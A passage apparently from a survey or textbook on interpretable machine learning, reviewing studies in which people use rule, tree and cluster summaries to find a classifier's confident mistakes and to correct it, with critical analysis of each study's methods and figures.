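The guarantee depends on the least accurate summary. Suppose the designer in the running example uses ten clusters, all of which are labeled blue. The correct classifier labels 100 of the 1,041 points red, so its summary is wrong on 9.6% of points. That makes ρ at least 9.6%, so the guarantee can limit the error to 19.2% at best. A program that labels every point blue has an error of 9.6%, so the guarantee is useless here.

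The proof also limits the number of rounds to n × log₂(2N), where N is the number of possible inputs and n is the size of the smallest set of examples that singles out the correct summary. If n is 50 and N is 1,041, the limit is about 550 rounds, far more than most people would sit through. The ideal teacher also knows the correct summary and finds every difference from it without misreading anything. The result supports the idea that a summary can be enough to teach from, but gives little indication of how well a person would do it.

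### Tests with a simulated supervisor

Popordanoska and colleagues tested cluster summaries on one artificial data set, the red and blue points of the running example. They divided the data into ten clusters. In each round, a computer program acted as the supervisor by choosing a cluster and returning the misclassified point nearest to its prototype. The classifier's F1 score rose much faster than with active learning, guided learning or random sampling. By the time the program ran out of mistakes to return, the classifier was as good as one trained on all the data.

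Popordanoska and colleagues then tested rule summaries with a system called HINTER, which takes its rules from a surrogate tree and collects one example per round for 100 rounds. They ran it on the same artificial data, 15 public data sets and 15 altered versions of those sets. To make each altered version, they divided the cases into 100 clusters, reversed the labels in ten of them and gave the altered cases 25 times the normal weight. They meant this to create areas where a classifier would make confident mistakes that counted heavily.

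The table gives F1 scores averaged over all rounds for some of the data sets. The active learning column gives the score of the better of the two versions for each data set.

| Data set | HINTER | Active learning | Guided learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial red and blue points | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| wine | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| australian | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| german | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
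| phoneme | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| australian, altered | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| banknote, altered | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

HINTER had a large advantage only on the artificial data, which Popordanoska and colleagues had designed to contain many separate groups that active learning would miss. On the 15 public data sets, it beat the better active learner on seven, tied on one and lost on seven. On the altered versions of these data sets, it won on seven and lost on eight. The average difference was less than 0.01 for both the original and altered versions.

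Comparing HINTER with the better of two active learners is slightly harsh. Against the learner that asks about the least certain cases, HINTER won on seven of the altered data sets, tied on three and lost on five, which is still a small advantage in conditions that should have suited it. Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that their method tends to learn better classifiers when confident mistakes are present, but their figures support this clearly only for the artificial data.

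These experiments don't show that rules work better than clusters, although both included the same artificial data. The simulated supervisor chose clusters by their number of errors but rules by their F1 scores. It returned the mistake nearest the prototype in a cluster, but a random mistake in a rule. The number of training and test splits also differed. Popordanoska and colleagues published the cluster results as curves and the rule results as averages, and never ran both methods in the same experiment.

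A more serious obstacle is that nobody read either summary. The program used the clusters and rules only to divide the cases into groups, so the descriptions and prototypes, which distinguish the formats for a reader, had almost no effect on the results.

### What the simulated supervisor knows

A real supervisor doesn't always pick the part of the summary with the most mistakes. To imitate this, Popordanoska and colleagues made the choice of cluster partly random, using a formula known as softmax:

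P(cluster i) = exp(θ × errors in cluster i) / (sum of exp(θ × errors) over all clusters)

The number θ (theta) represents how well the supervisor understands the summary. At 0, every cluster is equally likely, and as θ grows, the choice concentrates on the worst cluster. Suppose three clusters have 8, 3 and 1 errors. With θ at 0.1, their weights are exp(0.8), exp(0.3) and exp(0.1), or 2.23, 1.35 and 1.11. Dividing each by the total gives the probabilities in the middle column:

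| Errors in the cluster | Chance of choosing it, θ = 0.1 | Chance of choosing it, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 0.1% |

Even with θ at 0.1, the program chooses the worst cluster almost half the time. To calculate these chances, it uses the number of errors in each cluster, which no person can see. Counting the errors requires the correct label of every case, and anyone who had those labels could train the classifier on them. The rule version has the same problem, because it finds the rule with the lowest F1 score by comparing each rule with the correct labels.

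A person, however, would see nothing in the labels or descriptions to suggest that one cluster is worse than another in the running example, where all ten clusters usually come out blue. They would have to rely on knowing where red points should be, or on a prototype that happened to be a missed red point.

The program also finds the mistake within the cluster, and the experiment doesn't count that search. The classifier labels 1,017 points blue and is wrong about 76 of them, or roughly one in 13. A person who checked these points at random would look at about 13 to find each mistake, but the experiment counts only the last one. For active learning, it counts every label, including those that match the classifier's prediction.

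The benefit may therefore have come from the supply of mistakes rather than from the summaries. The results for less attentive supervisors also suggest this. With θ at 100, the program chose the worst rule about 90% of the time. With θ at 10, it did so only 50% to 80% of the time, yet the classifier learned almost as well. Lowering θ to 1 did little harm on the artificial and banknote data, and it helped on german. Popordanoska and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works even with inattentive supervisors, but even an inattentive simulated supervisor always returned a mistake while any remained. A fairer test would add a program that returns random mistakes without using a summary. If it did as well as HINTER, the summaries would have contributed nothing.

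The information available to the program also explains HINTER's excellent scores for narrative bias. If every case it returns is a mistake, the F1 score on those cases is 0, so the narrative bias is 0 minus the test F1, whatever the summary. On the adult data set, HINTER's test F1 was 0.64 and its narrative bias was −0.64. On australian, they were 0.83 and −0.83. The bias is the negative of the test F1 on 18 of the 30 public and altered data sets. On some of the others, such as iris, the program ran out of mistakes and returned random cases, which brought the bias closer to 0.

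So a better classifier automatically gets a more negative bias, and the measure can't show whether the summary gave an accurate picture. A person who saw only mistakes for 100 rounds might well underestimate the classifier. The figures for the altered data sets are even harder to interpret. Some biases for the competing methods are far above 1, up to 17.89, although two F1 scores can't differ by more than 1. This may be because the calculation included the extra weight on altered cases.

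### Searching groups for confident mistakes

A summary demands less of a person when software uses it to decide where to look and the person only supplies labels. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method of this kind for classifiers already in use. Its example is a classifier trained on images of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The classifier can separate these images by colour alone, so white dogs are unknown unknowns, which it confidently labels as cats.

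The method considers only cases that the classifier confidently puts in one important class, such as "cat". It first divides them into groups, each described by a combination of conditions on the features. A description has a lower penalty if it is short and covers cases with similar features and confidence scores. The method keeps adding the description that covers the most remaining cases relative to its penalty, until the descriptions cover every case.

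Next, the program chooses which group to sample. It asks a person to label one case from each group, then favours groups that have produced many mistakes, with a bonus for groups it has sampled little. This is a multi-armed bandit, a standard method for balancing promising options against unexplored ones. In the test on dogs and cats, the groups included white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. The program asked for fewer labels on white cats, which the classifier had been trained on and mostly got right.

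This works only if mistakes are concentrated in a few groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured concentration by entropy, which is low when a few groups contain most of the mistakes. Their groups had 32% to 37% lower entropy than random groups of the same sizes. For comparison, entropy is a third lower when mistakes are spread evenly over four groups than when they are spread evenly over eight.

The running example would be harder for the program. Suppose it divides the plane into 25 squares, each with one red group and about 38 blue points. The six squares with known red groups have no errors, and the other 19 have an error rate of about 10%. Even if the program learned exactly which squares to avoid, it would find a mistake with only one in ten labels, compared with one in 13 for random sampling of the points labelled blue. Smaller squares could isolate the red groups, but the program would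 need labels from many more squares.

Lakkaraju and colleagues say that the descriptions help people understand the mistakes, and they show examples for the images of dogs and cats. They didn't test this claim with readers. Their experiments also used stored labels in place of a person.

### People who contradict rules

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) tested whether rules help real people find mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The classifiers sorted film reviews and food reviews as positive or negative, and text messages as spam or not. Vandenhof and Law removed part of the training data to create blind spots.

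Short rules that didn't overlap summarised each classifier's confident answers. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad". A worker saw a rule and a text that satisfied it. If the text's true class differed from the class given by the rule, the worker reported a mistake. Otherwise, the worker tried to rewrite the text so that its true class changed but the rule still applied. For the film review rule, a worker could write "The best part of this film was the end", which is negative but contains "best" and not "bad". Workers could also give up on a text.

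Vandenhof and Law scored each method by the number of confident mistakes it found, minus a penalty for the workers' actions. Their method scored 67.5% higher than that of Lakkaraju and colleagues on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages. Part of this advantage arises because their workers could also write new texts, while the older method only finds mistakes among existing ones. An invented text may reveal a real flaw, but it may also be of a kind that the classifier would seldom receive.

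The more informative comparison is with workers who did the same task without rules. Rules helped a great deal on food reviews and text messages but not on film reviews, where their precision was only 60.7%. If a rule poorly describes the classifier's confident answers, a text that contradicts the rule often won't fool the classifier. This is the best direct evidence that rules can help people find mistakes, and it also shows how much less useful they are when they aren't faithful.

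Choosing the rules with a bandit made no large difference over choosing them at random. The workers therefore seem to have benefited from having a specific claim to contradict rather than from guidance on which one to pick. Vandenhof and Law didn't try trees or clusters, and they used classifiers that weigh individual words, for which rules about words are a natural summary.

### What people conclude from slices

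A supervisor who has labelled cases can use a program to group the classifier's mistakes into slices, but still has to work out what the mistakes in each slice have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested whether 15 computer science students with machine learning experience did this correctly. The classifier detected objects in photographs, and the test covered airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

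Between them, the students saw 60 sets of images. DOMINO and PLANESPOT, the two slice-finding programs described earlier, had produced 20 each, and the other 20 were random selections of the classifier's mistakes. Each student looked at 12 sets, with up to 20 images from each, and for each set wrote down a group on which they thought the classifier did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students saw each set, which gave 180 hypotheses.

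Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses on a wider selection of images. For each hypothesis, they used software to find likely matches and confirmed up to 40 by hand. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the classifier's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general.

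| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Average number of images that matched the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 |
| PLANESPOT | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Slices were more useful than random mistakes, but only DOMINO's advantage was statistically clear. With PLANESPOT, about half of the hypotheses were wrong. The students found slices from both programs easier to describe than random mistakes, so they couldn't tell from ease of description which program would lead them to correct hypotheses.

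The students' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when a slice looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the hypothesis, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two programs. This is probably due to the selection effect described earlier. For example, a student correctly notices that the images all show trains at night, but can't see the many night trains that the classifier detected.

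People also interpret the same slice differently. All three students gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the slices, and all three disagreed for 30%. A team could have several people interpret each slice and then test every suggestion. A single supervisor should treat their own interpretation as one of several possible.

The students saw images without written descriptions, so the study doesn't show how people would use a full cluster summary. A good description might reduce disagreement, but it could also make a wrong hypothesis more convincing, because everyone would start from the same phrase.

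### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Few newer tools have had a comparable test. For *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared the program with its predecessor, and all four preferred the new version on every criterion, including how useful its slices were for improving the model. But nobody checked whether the practitioners had identified real weaknesses, and Johnson and colleagues' results give good reason not to equate preferring a tool with finding real weaknesses.

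*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) tested a cluster-based tool with two experts who thought aloud as they worked. They had to say which class the forest misclassified most and how representative the clusters were. These are the right questions for a supervisor, but the study had only two participants and didn't compare the tool with another format, so it can only reveal problems with the tool.

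*VISLIX* (2025) lets experts change a slice or create one by typing a description. One expert searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted a slider until the slice contained five false detections and eight missed cars. Precision was 0.38 and recall was 0.27, which implies three correct detections. The expert concluded that snow, branches and poor visibility could affect the model. That is plausible, but 16 cases chosen with a slider are weak evidence. Another expert noticed that some apparent mistakes were cars that the model had found but the human labeller had overlooked. Supervisors should therefore check the labels in a slice before concluding that the classifier is wrong.

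Other recent work evaluates slices without people. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures whether each slice consists mostly of cases from a single known weakness. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) looks for high-error slices that are as coherent as possible, so that they are easier to interpret. Both aims are reasonable for producing readable slices, but these measures can't replace a check on the wider group, because coherent slices with high error rates misled many of the students.

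### Checking a description on all matching cases

A supervisor can check a description of a slice by measuring the classifier's accuracy on every case that matches the description, not only on those in the slice. Suppose a slice contains 20 refused loan applications, 18 of which the classifier should have approved, and the supervisor describes them as "self-employed applicants under 30". If 400 applications fit this description and the classifier is wrong on 36 of them, its error rate for the group is 9%. If its overall error rate is also 9%, the description doesn't identify a weakness.

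Finding the cases that match a description takes a single filter when the data is a table of features, and the descriptions in rules and trees are already in the form a filter needs. Texts and images are harder because someone has to judge whether each case matches. A keyword search misses too many matches. In one set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location.

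In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) use language models to automate this, a method they call semantic slicing. Their program, SemSlicer, turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question about each text. A strong language model can label a few examples, and a smaller model then answers the question for the whole data set. A designer can make the slices more accurate by adding examples or having a person edit the question.

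The best fully automatic version of SemSlicer had an average F1 score of 72% when measured against existing labels for 26 groups, such as texts about particular religions or reviews of particular products. Human editing raised the score to 76%. The automatic version still identified all seven groups on which the classifiers did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. Labelling 6,000 texts with it cost about $1.70 per group, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers.

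Imperfect matching can still distort the size of a weakness. On texts about homosexual people, one classifier's accuracy was 82.8% according to the human labels, against 93.5% for all texts. SemSlicer's matches gave 87.8%, which revealed the weakness but made it look about half as large. A supervisor who wants to know how serious a problem is should check some of the matches by hand. Current language models would probably match texts more accurately than the old ones in this test.

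A yes-or-no match can also be too crude for descriptions such as "poor visibility", which apply to some images more than others. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives each case a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a description. It then checks whether the error rate rises consistently with the score. A description that fits a few failures only by chance is unlikely to pass this test.

Sometimes the check shows that the supervisor has described the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues worked with a researcher who studied how well language models' judgements matched those of different groups of people. The researcher asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words like "she". After looking through them, the researcher realised they wanted texts about imbalances of power, and asked for those instead. The new slices showed that, on texts about power imbalances related to age, the model's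 judgements matched those of people over 40 much less closely, a pattern the researcher hadn't seen in the data as a whole.

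## Correcting the classifier through the explanation

Once a supervisor has confirmed a weakness, they can edit the explanation to show what the classifier should do instead. If the explanation is a surrogate, the edit changes only the surrogate. A loan officer who lowers an age limit in a surrogate tree from 30 to 26 gets a corrected tree, but the classifier goes on refusing 28-year-olds until something carries the change over to it. Teso and colleagues sort existing methods by how they do this:

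- New training data. The designer relabels old cases or creates new ones that follow the edited rule, then retrains the classifier.
- Constraints. The training procedure penalises or forbids a classifier that breaks the correction.
- Post-processing. The classifier stays as it is, and software applies the supervisor's rules to its inputs or answers. A layer of such rules is called an overlay.

A designer can also replace the classifier with the edited tree or rule list. The new classifier then follows the supervisor's edits exactly, but it lacks anything the old one had learned that the tree or rule list left out.

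### Editing rules and trees

A supervisor can edit a rule by changing a threshold or the class, or by adding or deleting a condition. They can also add, delete or reorder whole rules. The same edit can have different effects in a rule list and a decision set. Suppose a loan officer deletes "if age is 24 or less, refuse" from the rule list in the first section. A 22-year-old who earns 60,000 now falls under the next rule, which approves anyone earning more than 50,000. If the officer deletes the same rule from the decision set, no rule covers this applicant.

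Edits near the top of a tree have the widest effects. If the officer raises the salary threshold in the loan tree's first question to 60,000, everyone who earns between 50,000 and 60,000 moves to the branch with questions meant for lower earners. A narrow exception is safer as a new question just above a leaf, or as a new rule at the top of a rule list.

A new rule in a decision set may conflict with an old one. Software can assign cases that both rules cover to one of the two, but Yang and van Leeuwen (2022) point out in *Rule Sets Ready for Interactive Machine Learning* that this may leave experts with many more rules to examine.

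### A loan rule with the wrong age limit

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26, but its classifier was trained on old decisions and may still refuse people aged 27 to 30.

With their overlay, the supervisor changes 30 to 26 in the rule, and the software stores the old and new versions. Suppose a 28-year-old with a master's degree who earns 60,000 now applies:

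1. The classifier refuses the application.
2. The software finds that the applicant satisfies the new rule but not the old one.
3. It changes the applicant's age to 31, just above the old limit, and leaves everything else alone.
4. It runs the classifier on the altered application.
5. If the edit is a soft constraint, the software returns the classifier's second answer. If it is a hard constraint, the software returns "approve" whatever the second answer is.

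The two kinds of constraint differ when the classifier has another reason to refuse. Both applicants below are 28, earn 60,000 and have a master's degree:

| Applicant | Classifier's answer at 28 | Classifier's answer at 31 | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debts | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Large debts | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

The soft constraint corrects the age limit without changing how the classifier treats debt, but it only works if the surrogate has the old limit right. If the classifier really starts approving people at 33, changing the age to 31 has no effect. The edit can also fail if the classifier relies on something related to age, such as years in work, which the software leaves unchanged. A hard constraint always takes effect, but it approves the applicant with large debts. It is therefore suitable for a legal requirement,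 but not for a rule that only summarises the classifier's behaviour.

The designer could make the same correction with new training data by finding past applicants aged 27 to 30 who meet the other two conditions, changing their labels from "refuse" to "approve", and retraining. But the old labels don't show why the bank refused each person, so changing all of them would teach the classifier to approve people in this age group who have large debts. The designer could avoid this by using the overlay's method and relabeling only the applicants whom the old classifier would approve if they were 31.

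Retraining can also change decisions outside the edited group, or change too few inside it. A logistic regression has a single weight for age, so it can't easily treat 28-year-olds with a master's degree differently from other 28-year-olds. If the bank has few past applicants in the group, the new labels may hardly affect the classifier. For such cases, *FROTE* (2022) generates artificial cases that follow both the edited rule and the patterns in the existing data. After any retraining, the designer should check the classifier on new cases inside and outside the edited group.

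According to Teso and colleagues, the overlay's results get worse when the desired behaviour is very different from the classifier's, whereas *FROTE* can handle quite large differences. The overlay takes effect immediately, and the supervisor can undo an edit by deleting it. A supervisor could sensibly use an overlay on the day the policy changes and retrain the classifier once there are enough new cases.

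### Tests of the overlay

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public data sets with a simulated supervisor. They first learned a set of rules from all the data. Whenever the surrogate's rule or answer for a case differed from these rules, the simulated supervisor supplied the better rule as a correction. The classifier was a logistic regression, and they repeated each experiment 50 times.

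In the first experiment, the classifier started with a fifth of the data and was retrained after each further fifth. Between retrainings, soft constraints improved its accuracy and usually did better than hard constraints. The exception was a data set of tic-tac-toe positions, where a few exact rules determine the answer and hard constraints did best.

The second experiment compared two classifiers. One kept the first fifth of the data as its training set and received only soft corrections, while the other was retrained as usual. On tic-tac-toe, the retrained classifier performed better after one retraining. On a data set of banknotes, the corrected classifier performed only slightly worse than the retrained one.

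In the third experiment, the classifier started with only 2% of the data. Active learning, with retraining after every ten labels, quickly overtook soft constraints, but hard constraints soon overtook it. Daly and colleagues conclude that feedback in the form of rules can have more effect than labels. The comparison gives rules an advantage, though, because each correction supplied a whole rule learned from the full data set, while each label supplied the answer for one example. With enough hard constraints, the system mostly applies the simulated supervisor's own rules, which were between 90% and 99% accurate and which no real supervisor would have ready.

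Daly and colleagues also ruled out conflicting corrections from the simulated supervisor in advance. Two loan officers editing the same system over several months would probably make some, so a real overlay needs to check each new rule against the stored ones.

### What people do with an editor

Real users may make much less use of an editor than simulated users do. *Editable Machine Learning Models?* describes a program in which people can change, delete, add and reorder rules, then measure the accuracy of the result. In early trials, paid online participants tended to only delete rules, which was the easiest edit. They also found it hard to connect changes in accuracy with their edits, and the program had no easy way to undo the last edit. It would help with both problems if the program showed the effect of each edit before the user confirmed it.

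Experts may do better. *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) reports that giving experts machine-learned rules to work with improved their productivity on text analysis. Teso and colleagues describe a tic-tac-toe study in which people who could create, edit and remove rules were more satisfied with the system, though satisfaction doesn't measure the quality of their edits.

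*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with people. Its program, CoExplain, turns a tree that a person has edited into a neural network. Each question becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one active when the answer is yes and the other when it is no. For "is age above 30?", the 30 is a setting in both neurons, so changing the limit to 26 changes that setting in each. For each path through the tree, another neuron combines the answers, and the output adds up the paths that lead to the same class.

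The network starts out equivalent to the edited tree, and the user can then ask the program to improve it with training data. A cautious option adjusts only the thresholds, and the user can lock any they want to keep. A bolder option can also add, remove and rearrange questions. It minimises this sum:

(error on the training data) + λ₁ × (difference from the user's predictions) + λ₂ × (difference from the user's tree)

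The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders. High values keep the result close to what the user wrote.

Chen and colleagues recruited 43 people from a university. One group could only read a tree that described the AI, a second could edit it by hand, and a third could edit it with CoExplain's help. The tasks were to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers split each data set into two parts with different patterns. The original AI learned from one part, and everyone received a guideline rule based on the other, so the AI disagreed with what people had been told.

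| | Read only (15 people) | Edit by hand (14) | Edit with CoExplain (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer, tree hidden | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer, tree on screen | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline's data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| AI's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Average editing time | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

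The first two rows are averages over the three tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the better predictions to active learning in the educational sense, since people remember what they produce themselves. A simpler explanation is that people who could edit started from the guideline rule, and the AI then followed the rules they had written. The read-only group had studied the same guideline but had to predict the decisions of an AI that didn't follow it. A fairer comparison would give a read-only group an AI that already matched the guideline.

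The accuracy figures show that people can change a classifier's behaviour a great deal in a few minutes. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the data the classifier will be used on. If the guideline is right, accuracy rises by 22 to 26 percentage points, although the gain varied between tasks and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the original data is right, editing by hand lowers accuracy by 19 points and editing with CoExplain lowers it by 9. Part of the loss comes from replacing the old network with a copy of a small tree.

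An earlier study by the same researchers suggests that such losses will be common. Most of its 14 participants preferred rules that made sense to them, even when the guideline was more accurate. They often asked for help choosing thresholds. CoExplain provides this help, and its users accepted about 90% of the changes it suggested. That could mean the suggestions were good or that people deferred to the program. One participant accepted a complete reorganisation, believing that the AI would produce something better.

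Chen and colleagues also estimated how much labelling it would take to match the edits. On heart disease, retraining needed 148 labelled cases to fit the guideline as well as CoExplain did. At 6.6 seconds per label, that is about 16 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes of editing. But the guideline tree supplied these labels, so nobody did the labelling. People in the study also had a written rule to start from. A doctor who recognises misdiagnosed patients but has no rule in mind would take longer to write one.

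### Using corrections to single explanations

People can also correct a classifier through its explanations of single answers. In the 2007 email study by Stumpf and colleagues, the 13 students commented freely on how programs had sorted messages into folders. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when the researchers later fed some of these comments to a learning program.

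The students had made 331 suggestions, of which 53% were to use different words as evidence and 12% were to change a word's weight. Others required knowledge the program didn't have, such as who the company's chairman was. Some complaints were about the explanation rather than the classifier. One student objected that "points" was the only keyword shown. The program had used every word in the message but displayed only the most important ones it shared with a similar message, so there was no need to add or remove keywords in response.

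Stumpf and colleagues tried two ways of using students' suggestions about words. The first turned them into constraints. If a student rejected a word, the program dropped it. If a student thought a word important, the program had to give it a positive weight for that folder and treat it as better evidence than words the student hadn't chosen.

The second method, user co-training, treated each student's chosen words as a second classifier. For each unsorted message, the program counted the student's words for each folder and multiplied the count by its own confidence in that folder. It then added the ten messages with the clearest top-scoring folders to its training data, as if someone had labelled them.

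The researchers tested both methods on 371 messages from two folders and compared them with a program that learned only from the students' corrected folder labels. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Explanations the students had commented on | Labels only | Constraints | User co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (13 students) | 64% | 59% | 77% |
| Similar messages (12 students) | 64% | 61% | 68% |

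Constraints reduced accuracy on average. Students often chose words the program had already learned, such as "enron" for the Enron News folder, and other constraints forced its weights away from better values. User co-training was more accurate than labels alone for 11 of the 13 students whose explanations used keywords, but for only 7 of the 12 whose explanations used similar messages.

These gains look less impressive beside a simple baseline. A program that put every message in the Personal folder would be right 76% of the time, because 283 of the 371 messages belonged there. The best method averaged 77%. User co-training usefully improved a program that had learned badly from very few examples, but this result doesn't show that people's explanations produced a good classifier.

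Comments on rules made almost no difference to accuracy. For seven of the nine students with usable comments, accuracy with user co-training was the same as with labels alone, and for the other two it changed by one and three percentage points. This isn't a fair test of editing rules, because user co-training uses only the words people mention and discards the structure of the rule, so even a clear correction can lose its meaning.

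### How the chance to give feedback affects people

An explanation that reveals faults can be frustrating if the reader can't do anything about them. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted as being about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three words that most influenced each answer. Some participants could give no feedback, some could correct or confirm the label, and others could name three words that should matter.

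The first experiment used a classifier with 76.5% accuracy. Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, and the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. People fared worst when they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. In the second experiment, the classifier's accuracy was 94.4%, and neither explanations nor feedback clearly affected frustration. But people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback.

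During the experiments, the classifier never used the feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues applied it afterwards to see what it was worth:

| Classifier | Original accuracy | With corrected labels | With important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality, trained on 16 emails | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Higher quality, trained on 200 emails | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The gains were large only for the classifier trained on very few emails. Seeing explanations changed the results by less than 0.2 points, so here explanations affected how people felt about giving feedback but not how useful the feedback was. Each explanation highlighted words for a single answer, and a global summary might give people more to correct.

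Many participants expected the classifier to improve regardless of what they did. In the first experiment, 53% of those who couldn't give feedback thought it would later correctly classify an email it had misclassified. A supervisor who believes this may leave a known fault uncorrected. The interface should therefore show whether a correction has taken effect, along with the classifier's new answers on the cases that prompted it.

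### Correcting clusters

A supervisor can relabel a cluster, split it, merge it with another, or pick out cases from it to label. Relabelling is the quickest way to produce many training labels, but also the riskiest. In the running example, a cluster of about 104 points contains seven or eight red points that the classifier labels blue. Relabelling the whole cluster red would correct those points in the new training data but mislabel the other 96 or so.

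Splitting the cluster by similarity would probably leave about four missed points in each half. The supervisor would still have to find those points, and could then simply label them. Splits and merges also change only the summary, so the designer has to turn them into something that affects the classifier, such as labels for each new cluster or a penalty for treating two merged groups differently.

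Most research on interactive clustering aims to produce better clusters. In *Clustering with a Reject Option* (2016), an analyst rejects clusters they don't find useful, and the program proposes new ones. The method worked on two real data sets. *Interactive Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) builds a tree of nested clusters from a user's answers to questions about small groups of cases. Some of the questions are chosen at random, because asking only about the most uncertain parts of the tree can leave the program with the wrong tree, a weakness that active learning also has with unknown unknowns.

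Kim and others presented an interactive version of the Bayesian Case Model in 2015. Users choose prototypes and important features, and the model regroups the data around those choices. This gives users control over the grouping, but if the classifier is a separate program, its answers stay the same.

Prototypes give more control when the classifier itself uses them. Teso and colleagues describe a method for image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes. The user marks a prototype as valid or invalid with one click, and retraining then penalises the classifier for using invalid ones. If a bird classifier has learned to rely on the photographer's watermark, a single click can affect how it classifies every picture with that watermark.

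### Which form gives more control

Rules and trees give a supervisor more control than clusters when the supervisor can say what should change. A new age limit, for example, has an exact meaning, software can apply it immediately, and anyone can list the applicants it affects. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues changed a classifier this way, but they were mostly students working from a supplied rule. The evidence that overlays improve accuracy comes from simulations. None of these studies asked people to correct the same classifier through clusters and through rules or trees, so the claim that rules and trees give more control is based mainly on how the methods work.

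Clusters are more useful when the supervisor recognises wrong answers but can't state a rule. A radiologist may see that a group of scans has the wrong label without being able to say which measured features distinguish them. Labelling a dozen of those scans and retraining then corrects the classifier better than inventing a threshold would.

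## Testing the choice of format on a real task

None of the studies so far compared rules, trees and clusters on people's everyday work, so a team that has to choose a format may need to run its own test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The designer calculates a stand-in for usefulness, such as fidelity or the number of rules.
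- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as forward simulation.
- Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real work, or part of it, with the explanation.

Functionally grounded evaluation suits formats that people have already been shown to be able to use, and methods that aren't ready to test on people. Human-grounded evaluation suits general questions, such as which explanations people follow best under time pressure. Only application-grounded evaluation tests the goal directly, but it is expensive because it takes experts' time. The tests with simulated supervisors were functionally grounded, and the experiments with meals for aliens were human-grounded.

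The simpler levels of testing are useful only if their results predict results in real work, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list whether they do as an open problem. They suggest building a large table of how well each explanation method works on each real task, then looking for patterns. They expect the best method to depend on the users' expertise, the time they have, and whether they want a general picture or the reason for one decision. If they are right, a tree that suits students with unlimited time may not suit a loan officer with five minutes.

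### Why a simplified task can mislead

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two experiments with the same 24 photographs of food. One used a proxy task, which stands in for the real work. In it, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge it to be above a given limit. In the other, 102 people judged for themselves whether each plate was above the limit, and most of them saw a recommendation from the AI.

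The AI explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised:

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
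| Real decision: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

On the proxy task, the two explanations worked equally well and most people preferred the similar plates. When people made the decision themselves, the similar plates helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes, but most people preferred the list. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The reason they give is that nobody can do the proxy task without studying the explanation, whereas people making a real decision can ignore it. A small follow-up supports this. When 11 people thought aloud while making the real decision, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people doing the proxy task had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. Think-aloud sessions are therefore useful for finding out how people misread a summary, but they are a poor test of whether people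 would read it at work.

The similar plates resemble prototypes and the ingredient lists resemble rules, so the experiment offers some support for showing prototypes to people who look for mistakes. But these were local explanations, and photographs make some mistakes obvious. When the AI mistook churros for sweet potato fries, people could see four plates of fries next to the churros. A loan officer would find it harder to spot a mistake by comparing rows of numbers.

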